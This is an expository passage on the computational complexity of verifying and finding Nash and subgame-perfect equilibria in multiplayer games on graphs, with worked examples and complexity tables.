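The guarantees for many players are weak. The usual method adds one player at a time. It fixes an action for the new player, finds an approximate equilibrium with error α among the others, and lets the new player mix the fixed action with a best response. Each step raises the error from α to 1/(2 − α), so an error of 1/2 becomes 2/3, then 3/4, and approaches 1 as players are added. Tang and colleagues improved on this by alternating between lowering the maximum regret and repairing the profile, while keeping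 a record of earlier repairs. But even an error of 1 − 1.5867/m, where m is the number of players, would let a player gain more than 99.8 per cent of the payoff range in a game with 1,000 players.

Deng and colleagues explain why a better kind of guarantee is unlikely. They prove that for every constant ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time under PPAD-ETH, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1. They convert a hard two-player game into a larger one where players submit sequences of action pairs from the original. Several rounds of filtering penalise sequences that score badly, and only players whose sequences avoid every penalty get 1, so the average payoff is always close to zero. Unless a profile of the large game reveals an approximate equilibrium of the small one, every player can gain almost 1 by deviating, so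 any profile with regrets below ε must reveal one. For ε = 0.99, the hard games must have more than 100 players, because the method that adds one player at a time already reaches 1 − 1/m for m players.

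## Checking a given profile on a game graph

On a payoff table, each player has a finite list of actions to test, but on a game graph even a player with a real choice at only one vertex may have infinitely many deviations. A profile can still be checked if finite machines carry out its strategies. A deviation affects payoffs only through the play it produces, and all the plays that one player can produce by deviating alone are paths in a single finite graph.

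### From deviations to paths

We treat one player, i, as the possible deviator and combine the game graph with the machines into a graph called the product. Each position in the product consists of a vertex and the current memory states of the machines. All the original arrows remain at i's vertices, but at another player's vertex the only arrow is the one that the owner's machine chooses. The machines update their memory along each arrow as they read the vertices.

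The infinite paths from the starting position of the product are exactly the plays that player i can produce while the others keep their strategies, including plays from strategies that need unlimited memory. So player i has a profitable deviation if and only if i strictly prefers one of these paths to the outcome of the profile.

The outcome is easy to compute. If all the players follow their machines, each position has one successor. There are finitely many positions, so the play must return to one it has already visited and repeat from then on. Such a play, a finite beginning followed by an endlessly repeated cycle, is called a lasso.

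Brice and colleagues examine a profile in the a-b-c game, where each loop at b gives a reward of 1 and the payoff is the long-run average reward. In this profile, player 1 stays at a forever, but if the token reached b, player 2 would loop there once and then move to c. A single machine with two memory states, q₀ and q₁, can carry out both strategies.

| Memory | Current vertex | Next vertex | New memory |
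|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | a | a | q₀ |
| q₀ | b | b | q₁ |
| q₁ | b | c | q₁ |
| q₁ | c | c | q₁ |

If player 1 deviates, the product starts at (a, q₀), where player 1 can loop or move to (b, q₀). From (b, q₀) the only path goes to (b, q₁) and then (c, q₁), where the token stays. Every path ends in a loop at a or c and gives player 1 a payoff of 0, the same as the profile's outcome. If player 2 deviates, the only path loops at a, because player 1 never leaves. These four positions cover all of the infinitely many deviations, and none is profitable, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

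### The deviation game

The method above computes the outcome first and then looks for a better path. Brice and colleagues instead build the two plays together in one graph, which they call the deviation game. A path through it has up to three stages:

1. Someone chooses a suspect, player i.
2. A single token follows the machine, as if everyone obeyed.
3. At one of i's vertices, the token may split into two. The obedient token takes the machine's arrow and the deviating token takes another one. From then on the tokens move side by side, each with its own copy of the machine's memory. The obedient token always follows the machine. The deviating token follows it at the other players' vertices and may take any arrow at i's.

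The check uses a game with two new players, Adam and Eve. Adam's payoff is what player i gets when everyone follows the profile, and Eve's is what i gets in a play where i may deviate. If the two plays never diverge, the payoffs are equal. Eve makes all the choices, including which player i to suspect, so the check is a search through a graph. Brice and colleagues prove that the profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no path gives Eve strictly more than Adam.

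The proof follows from how the graph is built. If player i has a profitable deviation, the original outcome and the deviating play agree up to some vertex that i controls. Eve can split the token there and trace both plays. Conversely, the deviating half of any path is a play that i can produce by changing only their own strategy, so a path that favours Eve gives a profitable deviation.

With n players, |V| vertices and |Q| memory states, the deviation game has at most 1 + n|Q||V| + n(|Q||V|)² positions. For the a-b-c game and the machine above, this bound is 85, but Eve can reach only six positions. If she suspects player 2, the token loops at a forever. If she suspects player 1, she can split the token after any number of rounds. The token that follows the profile then stays at a, while the deviating one goes to b, loops once and ends at c. Eve collects a reward of 1 on the way and Adam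 collects nothing, but a single reward doesn't affect a long-run average, so both get 0.

With discounted payoffs, that one reward would count. If player 1 leaves a at once, the loop at b comes one step later and is worth λ, the discount factor. The profile's outcome is worth 0, so the profile would not be an equilibrium.

### Checking every subgame

To test whether a profile is subgame-perfect, Brice and colleagues change only the second stage. Before the split, Eve may now move the single token along any arrow of the graph, whoever owns the vertex, while the machine's memory changes as usual. She can therefore reach any history and look for a profitable deviation from there.

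In the a-b-c game, Eve suspects player 2 and moves the token from a to b, although player 1 plans to stay at a. The token loops once at b, as the machine prescribes. Eve then splits it into an obedient token, which moves to c and stays there, and a deviating token, which stays at b forever. Adam gets 0 and Eve gets 1, so the profile is not subgame-perfect. It depends on player 2's non-credible threat to leave b.

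Testing one move at a time would not have found this deviation. If player 2 stays at b for one extra round and then returns to the machine's plan, the token still ends at c and the payoff is still 0. No other change to a single move brings a gain. The deviation game lets the deviating token depart from the machine's plan at every one of the suspect's vertices, so it does not depend on the one-shot deviation principle, which can fail for mean-payoff goals.

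### The search for each kind of goal

The remaining step is to search a finite graph for a path that gives Eve more than Adam. Brice and colleagues show how to do this for five kinds of goal. The last two columns assume that the machine fully determines every move.

| Goal | Path that reveals a profitable deviation | Nash check | Subgame-perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | ends in a cycle where the lowest colour is odd for Adam and even for Eve | in P | in P |
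| Mean payoff | ends in a cycle where Eve's average reward is higher than Adam's | in P | in P |
| Quantitative reachability | reaches Eve's target before Adam's | in P | in P |
| Discounted sum | gives Eve a higher discounted sum than Adam | in P | in P |
| Energy | keeps Eve's running total from dropping below zero, but not Adam's | in P | coNP-complete |

For mean-payoff goals, the algorithm subtracts Eve's reward from Adam's on every arrow and looks for a reachable cycle with a negative total. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can detect such cycles. If there is none, Eve's total can never exceed Adam's by more than a fixed amount, however long the play lasts, and a fixed amount does not affect the average. For discounted sums, Brice and colleagues use a similar algorithm.

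Energy games are harder to check because a player's best move can depend on exactly how much energy is left. Suppose player 1 decides, for each of the numbers 3, 5 and 8, whether to add it to player 2's energy. Player 2 then has to take one of two exits, which use 11 and 12 units, and loses if the energy drops below zero. Player 2's machine always takes the exit that uses 12. This is a mistake only if player 2 has exactly 11 units, because with less both exits lose and with more both are safe. Player 2 can have exactly 11 because 3 + 8 = 11, so the profile is not subgame-perfect. If the exits use 12 and 13 units instead, and the machine always takes the one that uses 13, the profile is subgame-perfect because no selection of the three numbers adds up to 12.

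Checking subgame perfection in games like this means deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. The profile fails the check exactly when such numbers exist, so the check is coNP-hard. The Nash check avoids this difficulty because the machine determines what player 1 adds, so the algorithm has only one outcome to evaluate.

Brice and colleagues also consider machines that leave some moves open, which can represent a protocol that gives its participants some freedom. The question is then whether every profile the machine allows is an equilibrium. The check remains polynomial for the first four kinds of goal. In energy games, even the Nash check becomes coNP-complete, because a machine that leaves player 1's choices open allows a different profile for every selection of numbers.

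### One joint machine or one machine per player

Brice and colleagues describe the whole profile with one joint machine. Programs with different owners are more likely to be given as separate machines, one per player. Bruyère, Raskin and their co-authors proved that checking a profile given this way is PSPACE-complete.

A deviation can become very long. Suppose 30 players each own one vertex and have a machine with two memory states, 0 and 1. All the machines start in state 0. If player k's machine is in state 0 when the token reaches player k's vertex, it switches to 1 and sends the token back to player 1's vertex. If the machine is in state 1, it switches to 0 and sends the token on to player k + 1's vertex, or to a target if k is 30. The machines act as the digits of a binary counter, so the token reaches the target only when the counter overflows, after more than two billion moves.

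Another player decides at the start whether to send the token into the counter or to a vertex where it stays forever. This player wants the token to reach the target but plans to send it to that vertex. Sending it into the counter is a profitable deviation because the token then eventually reaches the target. An algorithm that follows the play step by step needs two billion steps to confirm this, although the graph has only 33 vertices.

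To prove that polynomial memory is enough, Bruyère and Raskin represent each player's preferences by a finite automaton that reads two plays side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. For each player i, they combine this automaton with two others. One checks that the first play is the outcome of the profile, and the other checks that i can produce the second play while the other players follow their machines. The profile is not an equilibrium exactly when some player's combined automaton accepts a pair of plays.

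The combined automaton has exponentially many states because it tracks the memory of every machine. With 50 machines of two states each, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. But each combination takes only 50 bits to store, and the algorithm never needs the whole automaton. It guesses a lasso-shaped pair of plays one step at a time, and stores only the current state, the state where the cycle began, counters for the length, and the highest priorities seen on the cycle. Any guessing algorithm that uses polynomial memory can be converted into one that uses polynomial memory without guessing, so the check is in PSPACE.

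The proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard uses the same idea as the counter. Bruyère and Raskin start from a Turing machine whose tape has only n cells. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is PSPACE-complete. They create one player for each cell, and that player's memory stores the letter in the cell. The vertices of the graph are pairs (q, k), where q is the Turing machine's state and k is the position of its head. Player k owns (q, k), and player k's machine uses its stored letter to compute the new letter, the new state and the direction in which the head moves.

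An extra player, whose goal is for the Turing machine to accept, chooses at the start between a dead end and the simulation. The profile sends this player to the dead end, so it is an equilibrium exactly when the Turing machine does not accept. The extra player's goal is only to reach certain vertices, so the difficulty comes from the number of machines, not from complicated preferences.

This is consistent with the polynomial results of Brice and colleagues, because the two problems measure input size differently. A joint machine for the 30-player counter has 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of that machine may still take time exponential in the total size of the 30 small machines. Converting a joint machine into separate ones takes little computation, since all the players see the same history and each can keep a copy of the joint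 memory. The reverse conversion multiplies the machines' numbers of states. With three players and ten states each, the joint machine has only 1,000 states, so for a fixed small number of players the two forms are about equally practical.

### Two players who share files

In a file-sharing example from *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016), two players simultaneously choose to upload or download in every round. A download succeeds only if the other player uploads in the same round, and each player wants to download successfully infinitely often. Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig studied the same system in 2010.

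In the first profile that Wooldridge and colleagues test, both players upload in the first round and then alternate between downloading and uploading. Because they always make the same move, no download ever succeeds. To find a profitable deviation, we fix player 1's machine, which has two states, one for uploading and one for downloading. The product has two positions, and play alternates between them whatever player 0 does. Player 0 only needs to download infinitely often in the first position, where player 1 uploads. Downloading in every round achieves this, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

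In the second profile both players only download. Again no download succeeds, but now neither player has a profitable deviation. If player 0 changes strategy, player 1 still never uploads, so player 0 still never succeeds. The same is true with the roles reversed. This is a weak equilibrium, like the one in Nash's game.

| Profile | Player 0 reaches the goal | Player 1 reaches the goal | Nash equilibrium? |
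|---|---|---|---|
| Both alternate, in step | no | no | no |
| Both only download | no | no | yes |
| Both alternate, one starting with a download | yes | yes | yes |
| Player 0 only downloads, player 1 alternates | yes | no | yes |

Wooldridge and colleagues say that in every equilibrium of this game either both players reach their goals or neither does. The profile in the last row is a counterexample. Player 0 reaches its goal and so has nothing to gain by deviating, while player 1 can't succeed with any strategy because player 0 never uploads. Player 0's deviation from the first profile, described above, leads to this same profile.

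Uploading does not lower player 1's payoff in this model, so player 1 has no reason to stop. If player 1 preferred not to upload when it got nothing in return, the last profile would no longer be an equilibrium.

### EAGLE

Wooldridge and colleagues checked both profiles with a program called EAGLE (Equilibrium Analyser for Game Like Environments), which Alexis Toumi, Julian Gutierrez and Michael Wooldridge had introduced in 2015 in *A Tool for the Automated Verification of Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games*. EAGLE takes the players, their strategies and their goals as input. The players and strategies are written in Reactive Modules, a language for describing systems whose parts run side by side. A module lists the true-or-false variables a player controls and a set of commands, each with a condition and an update the player may carry out when the condition holds. In the file-sharing game,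 player 0 controls u₀ for uploading and d₀ for downloading. The alternating strategy needs only one update command, which swaps the two values.

The goals are formulas of computation tree logic (CTL), which adds "on all paths" and "on some path" to the operators of linear temporal logic. Player 0's goal is AG AF (d₀ ∧ u₁), which means that every path from every reachable state eventually has a round in which player 0 downloads and player 1 uploads.

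CTL suits EAGLE because EAGLE's strategies may leave choices open, so a profile produces a tree of possible runs instead of a single play, and a goal describes the whole tree. EAGLE checks a profile by solving two standard kinds of CTL problem. Model checking determines whether a given system satisfies a formula, which can show whether a player already reaches the goal. Satisfiability checking determines whether any system satisfies a formula, which is the kind of problem that arises in searching for a deviation.

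The problem that EAGLE solves is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. With goals in linear temporal logic and one deterministic machine per player, the check is PSPACE-complete, according to Wooldridge and colleagues. The goals alone can make this check hard, even with a single player. Suppose that player controls every variable and the current play does not satisfy the goal. The profile is then an equilibrium exactly when no play satisfies the goal, and deciding this is PSPACE-complete.

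Wooldridge and colleagues describe EAGLE as an unoptimised prototype. *EVE* describes a later program that looks for equilibria and determines which properties hold in them, rather than checking a given profile.

### Games with chance

If players randomise or the graph contains random moves, a profile produces a probability distribution over plays. Fixing the strategies of all players but one leaves a Markov decision process, in which the remaining player chooses actions and chance determines what happens next with known probabilities. That player has a profitable deviation if the best expected payoff in this process is higher than their expected payoff from the profile.

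Suppose the file-sharing game lasts three rounds and player 0 needs only one successful download. Player 1 tosses a fair coin in each round to decide whether to upload. Player 0 plans to upload, then download, then upload, so it succeeds with probability 1/2. Backward induction gives the highest probability of success that player 0 can achieve. The table shows the probability of success for a player who has not succeeded yet.

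| Rounds left | Download now | Upload now | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 7/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 |

Always downloading raises player 0's chance of success from 1/2 to 7/8, so the profile is not an equilibrium. Player 0 does not need to randomise, because a Markov decision process like this one always has a best strategy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the number of rounds left.

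Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, determined how hard this check is when there are many players. Each player wants to reach a target within a fixed number of steps and has a separate finite machine, which may randomise its actions but not its memory updates. The number of steps is written in binary, so a short input can describe a very long game. Probabilities have a limited number of digits, so they cannot be irrational.

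Checking whether a given profile is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, whereas checking whether it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE. Unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal, the stricter condition is therefore easier to check, which is counterintuitive because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

The reason is the one-shot deviation principle, which also holds in these games. If a profile isn't subgame-perfect, some player can increase their chance of success by changing a single move after some history. An algorithm can guess the history and the better move, then compare the player's chances with and without the change. These probabilities may have exponentially many digits, but polynomial memory is enough to compute and compare them one digit at a time.

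The Nash check cannot use this shortcut because it counts only gains from the start of the game, and a player may have to make several changes together to get such a gain. In a long game, a profitable deviation may require changes in exponentially many situations. Rajasekaran and Vardi's algorithm therefore writes out the whole decision process and solves it, which takes exponential time.

They prove that no essentially faster method exists by simulating an alternating Turing machine, in which some steps allow a choice and others require every possible continuation to succeed. As in the proof of Bruyère and Raskin, a separate player stores each tape cell, and an extra player decides whether to start the simulation. The extra player also makes the choices, while coin tosses pick the continuation at steps where all must succeed. This player wins with certainty only if the machine accepts.

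If the extra player does not start the simulation, they win with probability 1 − 0.25^(F−1), where F is the number of steps in the game. If the machine rejects, starting the simulation lowers their chance of winning, because however they play it, they lose with probability greater than 0.25^(F−1). The profile in which this player declines to start the simulation is an equilibrium exactly when the machine rejects.

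In a game without random events, a deviation leads to a single play, which an algorithm can guess one step at a time without storing the earlier steps. When there are random events, a deviation needs a plan for every possible outcome of those events, and the algorithm has to account for all of the outcomes to determine whether the deviation is profitable.

### Stationary strategies and very small probabilities

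*ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) considers games with no time limit, in which the players take turns and some moves are random. A player receives a payoff when the token reaches a final vertex, and 0 if it never does. The strategies are stationary, so they may randomise but depend only on the current vertex. Because they use no memory, fixing the other players' strategies gives a decision process with the same vertices as the game.

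The difficulty is that, in this setting, exact equilibria whose payoffs lie within given limits may need extremely small probabilities. Asadi and colleagues construct five-player games in which every stationary equilibrium that gives one particular player an expected payoff of 1 uses the probability 1/2^(2ⁿ), where n grows with the size of the game. In these games, each of a series of probabilities must be the square of the one before, starting from 1/2. At n = 30, the last probability would take more than a billion binary places to write out.

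Floating-point numbers solve this problem because they store only a few leading digits and an exponent. For the number above, the exponent is about a billion, which takes only 31 bits. Rounding the probabilities of an exact equilibrium changes the payoffs slightly, so the rounded profile may be only an ε-equilibrium.

To check a profile, the algorithm estimates each player's payoff to within ε/8 and tests whether the player's best deviation would yield roughly 3ε/4 more than this estimate, again with an error of up to ε/8. A profile always passes if no player can gain more than ε/8 and always fails if some player can gain more than ε. If the largest possible gain is between these limits, the profile may pass or fail.

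Checking whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium is in coNP. Each player has a best response that is deterministic and stationary, so a player who can gain by deviating can do so by choosing one arrow at each of their vertices. An algorithm can estimate the payoff of such a choice in polynomial time. A player with 40 vertices and two arrows at each has more than a trillion possible choices, but a single profitable one is enough to show that the profile is not an equilibrium.

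When the probabilities are written out in full and the whole decision process is part of the input, an algorithm can find the best response in polynomial time. Writing the probabilities in floating-point form makes the test harder. Asadi and colleagues suspect that ε-equilibria never need probabilities too small to write out in full. In their five-player games, they found ε-equilibria that give the same player a payoff of 1 and whose probabilities are short enough to write out in full. If this is true in general, an algorithm could check ε-equilibria in polynomial time.

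## Deciding which plays can be equilibrium outcomes

The checks in the previous section require a complete profile, with a machine for every player. A protocol designer often has only a play that the protocol should produce, and wants to know whether any equilibrium produces it. An algorithm can't try every profile, because there are infinitely many. But most of what a strategy prescribes concerns histories that never occur in equilibrium, and for those the algorithm only has to determine whether the other players could make a deviation unprofitable.

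### Punishing strategies

In a turn-based game without chance, a play π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when, at every vertex on π, the other players have a punishing strategy against the player who owns that vertex. A punishing strategy against player i is a joint strategy for the other players, starting from the vertex where i leaves π, that prevents i from getting any outcome that i strictly prefers to π.

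One direction has a short proof. Suppose π is the outcome of an equilibrium s, and take any vertex on π that belongs to player i. From that vertex on, the other players' strategies in s already form a punishing strategy. If i had a continuation against them that was better than following π, i could follow π as far as the vertex and then switch, which would be a profitable deviation from s.

Conversely, suppose the punishing strategies exist. Every player follows π until someone leaves it. The deviator must be the owner of the vertex where this happens, so the others switch to the punishing strategy for that vertex. The outcome is therefore π if nobody leaves, and a player who leaves does no better. Bruyère and Raskin add that these instructions never conflict, because histories that leave π at different points share no continuation.

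For goals that depend only on the long run, such as parity and mean payoff, the condition is a comparison with valᵢ(v), the value of the vertex v for player i against all the others. A play π is an equilibrium outcome exactly when

valᵢ(v) ≤ uᵢ(π)

for every vertex v on π and its owner i. If the beginning of the play also matters, the value has to take the history into account. Bruyère and Raskin do this for a given lasso by pairing each vertex with the state of an automaton that compares the current play with the lasso. This produces one parity game for each player. Deciding whether a given lasso is an equilibrium outcome is therefore in both NP and coNP, while checking a full profile with one machine per player is PSPACE-complete. The outcome question seems easier because the algorithm can choose convenient punishing strategies and does not have to simulate the machines it receives.

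### The folk theorems

Game theorists knew this argument in the 1950s, long before computer scientists applied it to graphs. They applied it to games that the same players repeat for ever, and called the result the folk theorem because nobody had published it. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player in one round. By the folk theorem, if players care only about their long-run average payoff, every combination of averages that the game can produce is an equilibrium payoff, as long as each player gets at least their minmax payoff. If a player deviates, the others punish that player in every later round, and the gain from a single round does not affect the long-run average.

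In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player's minmax payoff is 1, because a player can always get at least 1 by informing. Suppose the players repeat a three-round cycle in which both stay quiet twice and player 1 informs alone once. Their average payoffs are 7/3 and 4/3, both above 1, so this is an equilibrium outcome. If player 1 instead informs alone in two of the three rounds, the averages are 8/3 and 2/3, and player 2 does better by always informing.

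If players discount the future, they must be patient enough for the punishment to outweigh the immediate gain from deviating. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires the threats to be credible. James Friedman showed in 1971 that threatening a return to an equilibrium of the one-round game is enough. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin later used limited punishments followed by rewards for the punishers.

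On a graph, the token's position changes what players can secure, so each player has a separate threshold at each vertex they own.

### From the condition to an algorithm

The constrained existence problem asks whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player's payoff lies within given bounds. The following algorithm solves it for win-or-lose goals that depend only on the long run.

1. Choose which players are to lose, within the bounds.
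2. For each of these players, solve the zero-sum game against everyone else, and delete the player's own vertices from which the player can force a win.
3. Search the remaining graph for a play on which exactly the chosen players lose.

The others win, so they have no reason to deviate. The losers pass only through vertices where the rest can stop them.

In the a-b-c game, both players win if the token visits b infinitely often. To find equilibrium outcomes in which both lose, the algorithm deletes b, because player 2 can force a win from there by staying. It keeps a, because player 1 cannot force a win from a when player 2 could move on from b to c. The only play left is the one that stays at a forever. To find outcomes in which both win, the algorithm deletes nothing, and every play that eventually stays at b is an equilibrium outcome. No play has exactly one winner. The only plays that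 no equilibrium produces are therefore those that pass through b and end at c, since player 2 could have won by staying at b.

The play that stays at a passes because the algorithm accepts any punishing strategy, including player 2's non-credible threat to move to c.

When payoffs are numerical, the algorithm deletes every vertex whose value to its owner exceeds the owner's intended payoff. Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak proved that constrained existence is NP-complete for mean-payoff games in which players do not randomise.

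### When nobody knows who deviated

When players move simultaneously, they may see that someone has deviated without knowing who. Suppose three players each contribute or abstain. If all three contribute, the token moves to a vertex called success and stays there. Otherwise it moves to failure, and player 3 must then send it to x or y, where it stays. Player 1 wants to reach x, player 2 wants to reach y, and player 3 wants to reach success.

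Players 1 and 2 lose if the token goes to success, and either of them can prevent this by abstaining. If everyone saw the actions, player 3 could send the token to y when player 1 had abstained and to x when player 2 had. Neither would gain by abstaining, so success would be an equilibrium outcome. If the players saw only the token's position, player 3 would have to make the same choice in both cases. Choosing x rewards player 1 for abstaining and choosing y rewards player 2, so no equilibrium leads to success, although there is a punishing strategy against each player separately.

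*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, by Patricia Bouyer, Romain Brenguier, Nicolas Markey and Ummels, handles this with a two-player game called the suspect game. Its players are Eve, who tries to show that a play π is an equilibrium outcome, and Adam, who tries to refute her. A position consists of the token's vertex and a set of suspects, which at first contains all the players. In each turn:

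- Eve proposes an action for every player.
- Adam chooses the next vertex. If it is the one to which Eve's proposal leads, Adam obeys and the suspects stay the same.
- If Adam chooses another vertex, a suspect remains one only if that player could have caused this move by changing their own action alone.

Eve wins if no player who remains a suspect forever prefers the resulting play to π. If no suspects remain, she wins because no single player could have produced the play. Bouyer and her co-authors prove that π is an equilibrium outcome exactly when Eve can propose actions that produce π if Adam always obeys, and can still win from every position along π if he stops obeying.

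In the example, Eve has to propose that all three players contribute. Adam moves the token to failure, and all three remain suspects, since any of them could have abstained. If Eve now proposes x, Adam obeys, and player 1 is a suspect who has gained. If she proposes y, the same is true of player 2, so Eve loses either way.

Suppose instead that two contributions are enough, and Eve again proposes that all three players contribute. One abstention can no longer cause failure, so if Adam moves the token to failure, no suspects remain and Eve wins. Success is therefore an equilibrium outcome. If Eve had proposed that only players 1 and 2 contribute, both would have been suspects after a failure, and she would have lost as before. So an algorithm must search through the proposed actions as well as the paths.

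With n players there are 2ⁿ possible sets of suspects, but the suspect game stays polynomial in the size of the original game. If k players are suspects after a move, each of them had at least two actions to choose from, so the table of moves at that vertex has at least 2ᵏ entries. The input is therefore at least as large as the number of subsets of these suspects. This argument fails if formulas describe the moves more compactly, and constrained existence then becomes PSPACE-hard even for reachability goals.

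### How hard the search is

*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, a follow-up by Purandar Bhaduri, considers the quality of equilibria, including the problem of deciding whether some equilibrium has at least k winners. The table compares this problem with constrained existence. Muller goals, in the last row, list exactly which sets of colours may occur infinitely often. P^NP∥ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that may submit one batch of questions to a solver for NP problems.

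| Goal of each player | Constrained existence | At least k winners |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Safety | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | P-complete | in P |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | P^NP∥-complete | NP-hard, in P^NP∥ |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For reachability goals, Eve's task becomes a safety game in which she must keep the token away from the targets of losing players who are still suspects. This game is easy to solve. An algorithm guesses a play and checks that Eve can win from every position along it. It only has to consider lassos whose initial path and repeated cycle are each no longer than the square of the number of vertices, because any equilibrium outcome can be replaced by such a lasso with the same winners.

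The problem is hard because it requires searching for a path. Suppose one player owns every vertex and moves through a series of vertex pairs, choosing "x" or "not x" for each variable of a logical formula. Each clause of the formula has its own player, who wins if the path visits one of the literals in that clause. The clause players never move and the first player always wins, so every profile is an equilibrium. An equilibrium in which everybody wins exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

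Büchi goals are easier because a play can keep cycling through a strongly connected part of the graph, where every vertex leads to every other, and visit all the targets there infinitely often. For each such part, the algorithm finds the players who have no target in it and deletes the positions from which at least one of them could win despite Eve. If the remaining positions are no longer strongly connected, it repeats the procedure on each smaller strongly connected part. A player with no target in a part has none in any smaller part of it, so a deleted position never becomes acceptable again, and the procedure ends after polynomially many steps.

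Without bounds on the payoffs, the question would be trivial for turn-based games with the goals in the table, because these games always have an equilibrium. Concurrent games may have none, and for reachability goals deciding whether one exists is also NP-complete. The proof reduces the question of whether a game has an equilibrium in which player i wins to the question of whether a modified game has any equilibrium. In the modified game, i and a new player first play a version of Matching Pennies that decides whether the token enters the original game or goes to a dead end. Player i wins at the dead end, and the new player wins if the token enters the game. If i would lose the original game, i can always gain by switching to the dead end and the new player can always gain by switching back, so there is no equilibrium. If i would win, neither gains by switching once the token enters the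 game.

Bhaduri also asks whether some equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no play, equilibrium or not, has all the same winners and at least one more. For Büchi goals this problem is in P, because only the winners of the largest strongly connected parts need checking. The results for other goals are less secure. The proof of NP-hardness for reachability goals uses the formula game above and assumes that a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists only if the formula can be true. But every profile of that game is an equilibrium, including any with a largest possible set of winners, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium always exists.

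The algorithm behind the upper bound has a similar gap. It answers "no" whenever some play has more winners than every equilibrium, but an equilibrium that only player 1 wins can be Pareto optimal even if players 2 and 3 both win some other play. A weaker upper bound of Σ₂ᵖ holds for reachability, safety, co-Büchi and parity goals, because an algorithm can guess an equilibrium outcome and then check whether any play has all the same winners and at least one more.

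### A prover who must not see the deviation

The algorithms above fix the winners first. This does not work when a player can rank plays into infinitely many grades, as Bruyère and Raskin's automata allow. For example, the player who wanted to leave v₀ eventually, but as late as possible, gives every delay a different grade. To decide whether such games have an equilibrium, Bruyère and Raskin use a game with two Provers and a Challenger.

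Prover 1 builds a play ρ one arrow at a time. At each step, Challenger either accepts the arrow or deviates by choosing another one on behalf of the vertex's owner. After a deviation, Prover 1 continues ρ, and a second play branches off in which Challenger moves for the deviator and Prover 2 moves for everyone else. This resembles the two tokens used to check a known profile, except that here no profile is given. The Provers win if Challenger never deviates, or if the deviator does not prefer the second play to ρ.

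Prover 1 sees only ρ and does not know whether Challenger has deviated. The game of leaving v₀ shows why this matters. It has one player and no equilibrium, so the Provers should lose. But a single Prover who saw everything could always win by looping at v₀ and adjusting ρ after Challenger deviated. If Challenger left after five loops, the Prover could make ρ leave after six, which the player prefers. If Challenger never left, there would be no deviation, and the Prover would win.

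A Prover who cannot see the deviation must choose ρ in advance, and Challenger can then always choose a play that the player prefers to ρ. The other Prover needs to see the deviation, because punishing a deviator means responding to their moves.

Bruyère and Raskin turn this game into an ordinary parity game with full information. The resulting algorithm's running time is exponential in the size of the graph and of the combined automata, and doubly exponential in the number of players. For a fixed number of players, the problem is in EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard. The conversion also shows that if an equilibrium exists, there is one in finite-memory strategies. The method does not cover mean-payoff goals in general, because no finite automaton can compare two plays by their long-run averages.

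### Credible punishments

Subgame perfection requires a punishing strategy that the punishers would carry out. Brice captures this with the negotiation function, which works with a requirement. A requirement assigns each vertex the lowest payoff its owner will accept from there. A play meets the requirement if, at every vertex it visits, the owner gets at least the payoff assigned to that vertex.

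A requirement assigns each vertex the payoff that its owner demands there. At first nobody demands anything. Each round of negotiation replaces the number at a vertex with the payoff its owner can secure when the other players may use only strategies that, after every history, allow some continuation meeting the current requirement. The first round gives the ordinary values, so the plays that meet them are the Nash equilibrium outcomes. Later rounds rule out more and more threats. When the numbers stop changing, the plays that meet them are the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria.

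| Round in the a-b-c game | a (player 1) | b (player 2) | c (player 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the first round, player 2 will not accept less than 1 at b, so it cannot threaten to move to c. Player 1 can therefore secure 1 by going to b. In the second round the requirement at a rises to 1, which excludes the play that stays at a forever.

Sometimes the demands rise until no play can meet them. Suppose two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass, starting with player 1. If player 1 stops, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 stops, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both pass forever, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 2.

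| Round | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the first round, each player can secure 1 by stopping. Player 1 would get less than that if both players passed forever, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium player 2 must plan to stop at some point, and player 1 can secure 2 by passing until then. But if player 1 always passes, player 2 can secure 2 by passing forever. No play gives both players 2, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. It does have Nash equilibria. In one of them, player 1 stops at once because player 2 threatens always to pass.

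Brice proves that constrained existence for subgame-perfect equilibria is NP-complete in co-Büchi, parity and mean-payoff games. For parity games, the best earlier algorithm, by Erich Grädel and Ummels, took exponential time. In mean-payoff games, rounds of negotiation may approach the final numbers without ever reaching them, so repeating the rounds does not give an algorithm. Brice therefore bounds how long the final numbers can be, so that an algorithm can guess them.

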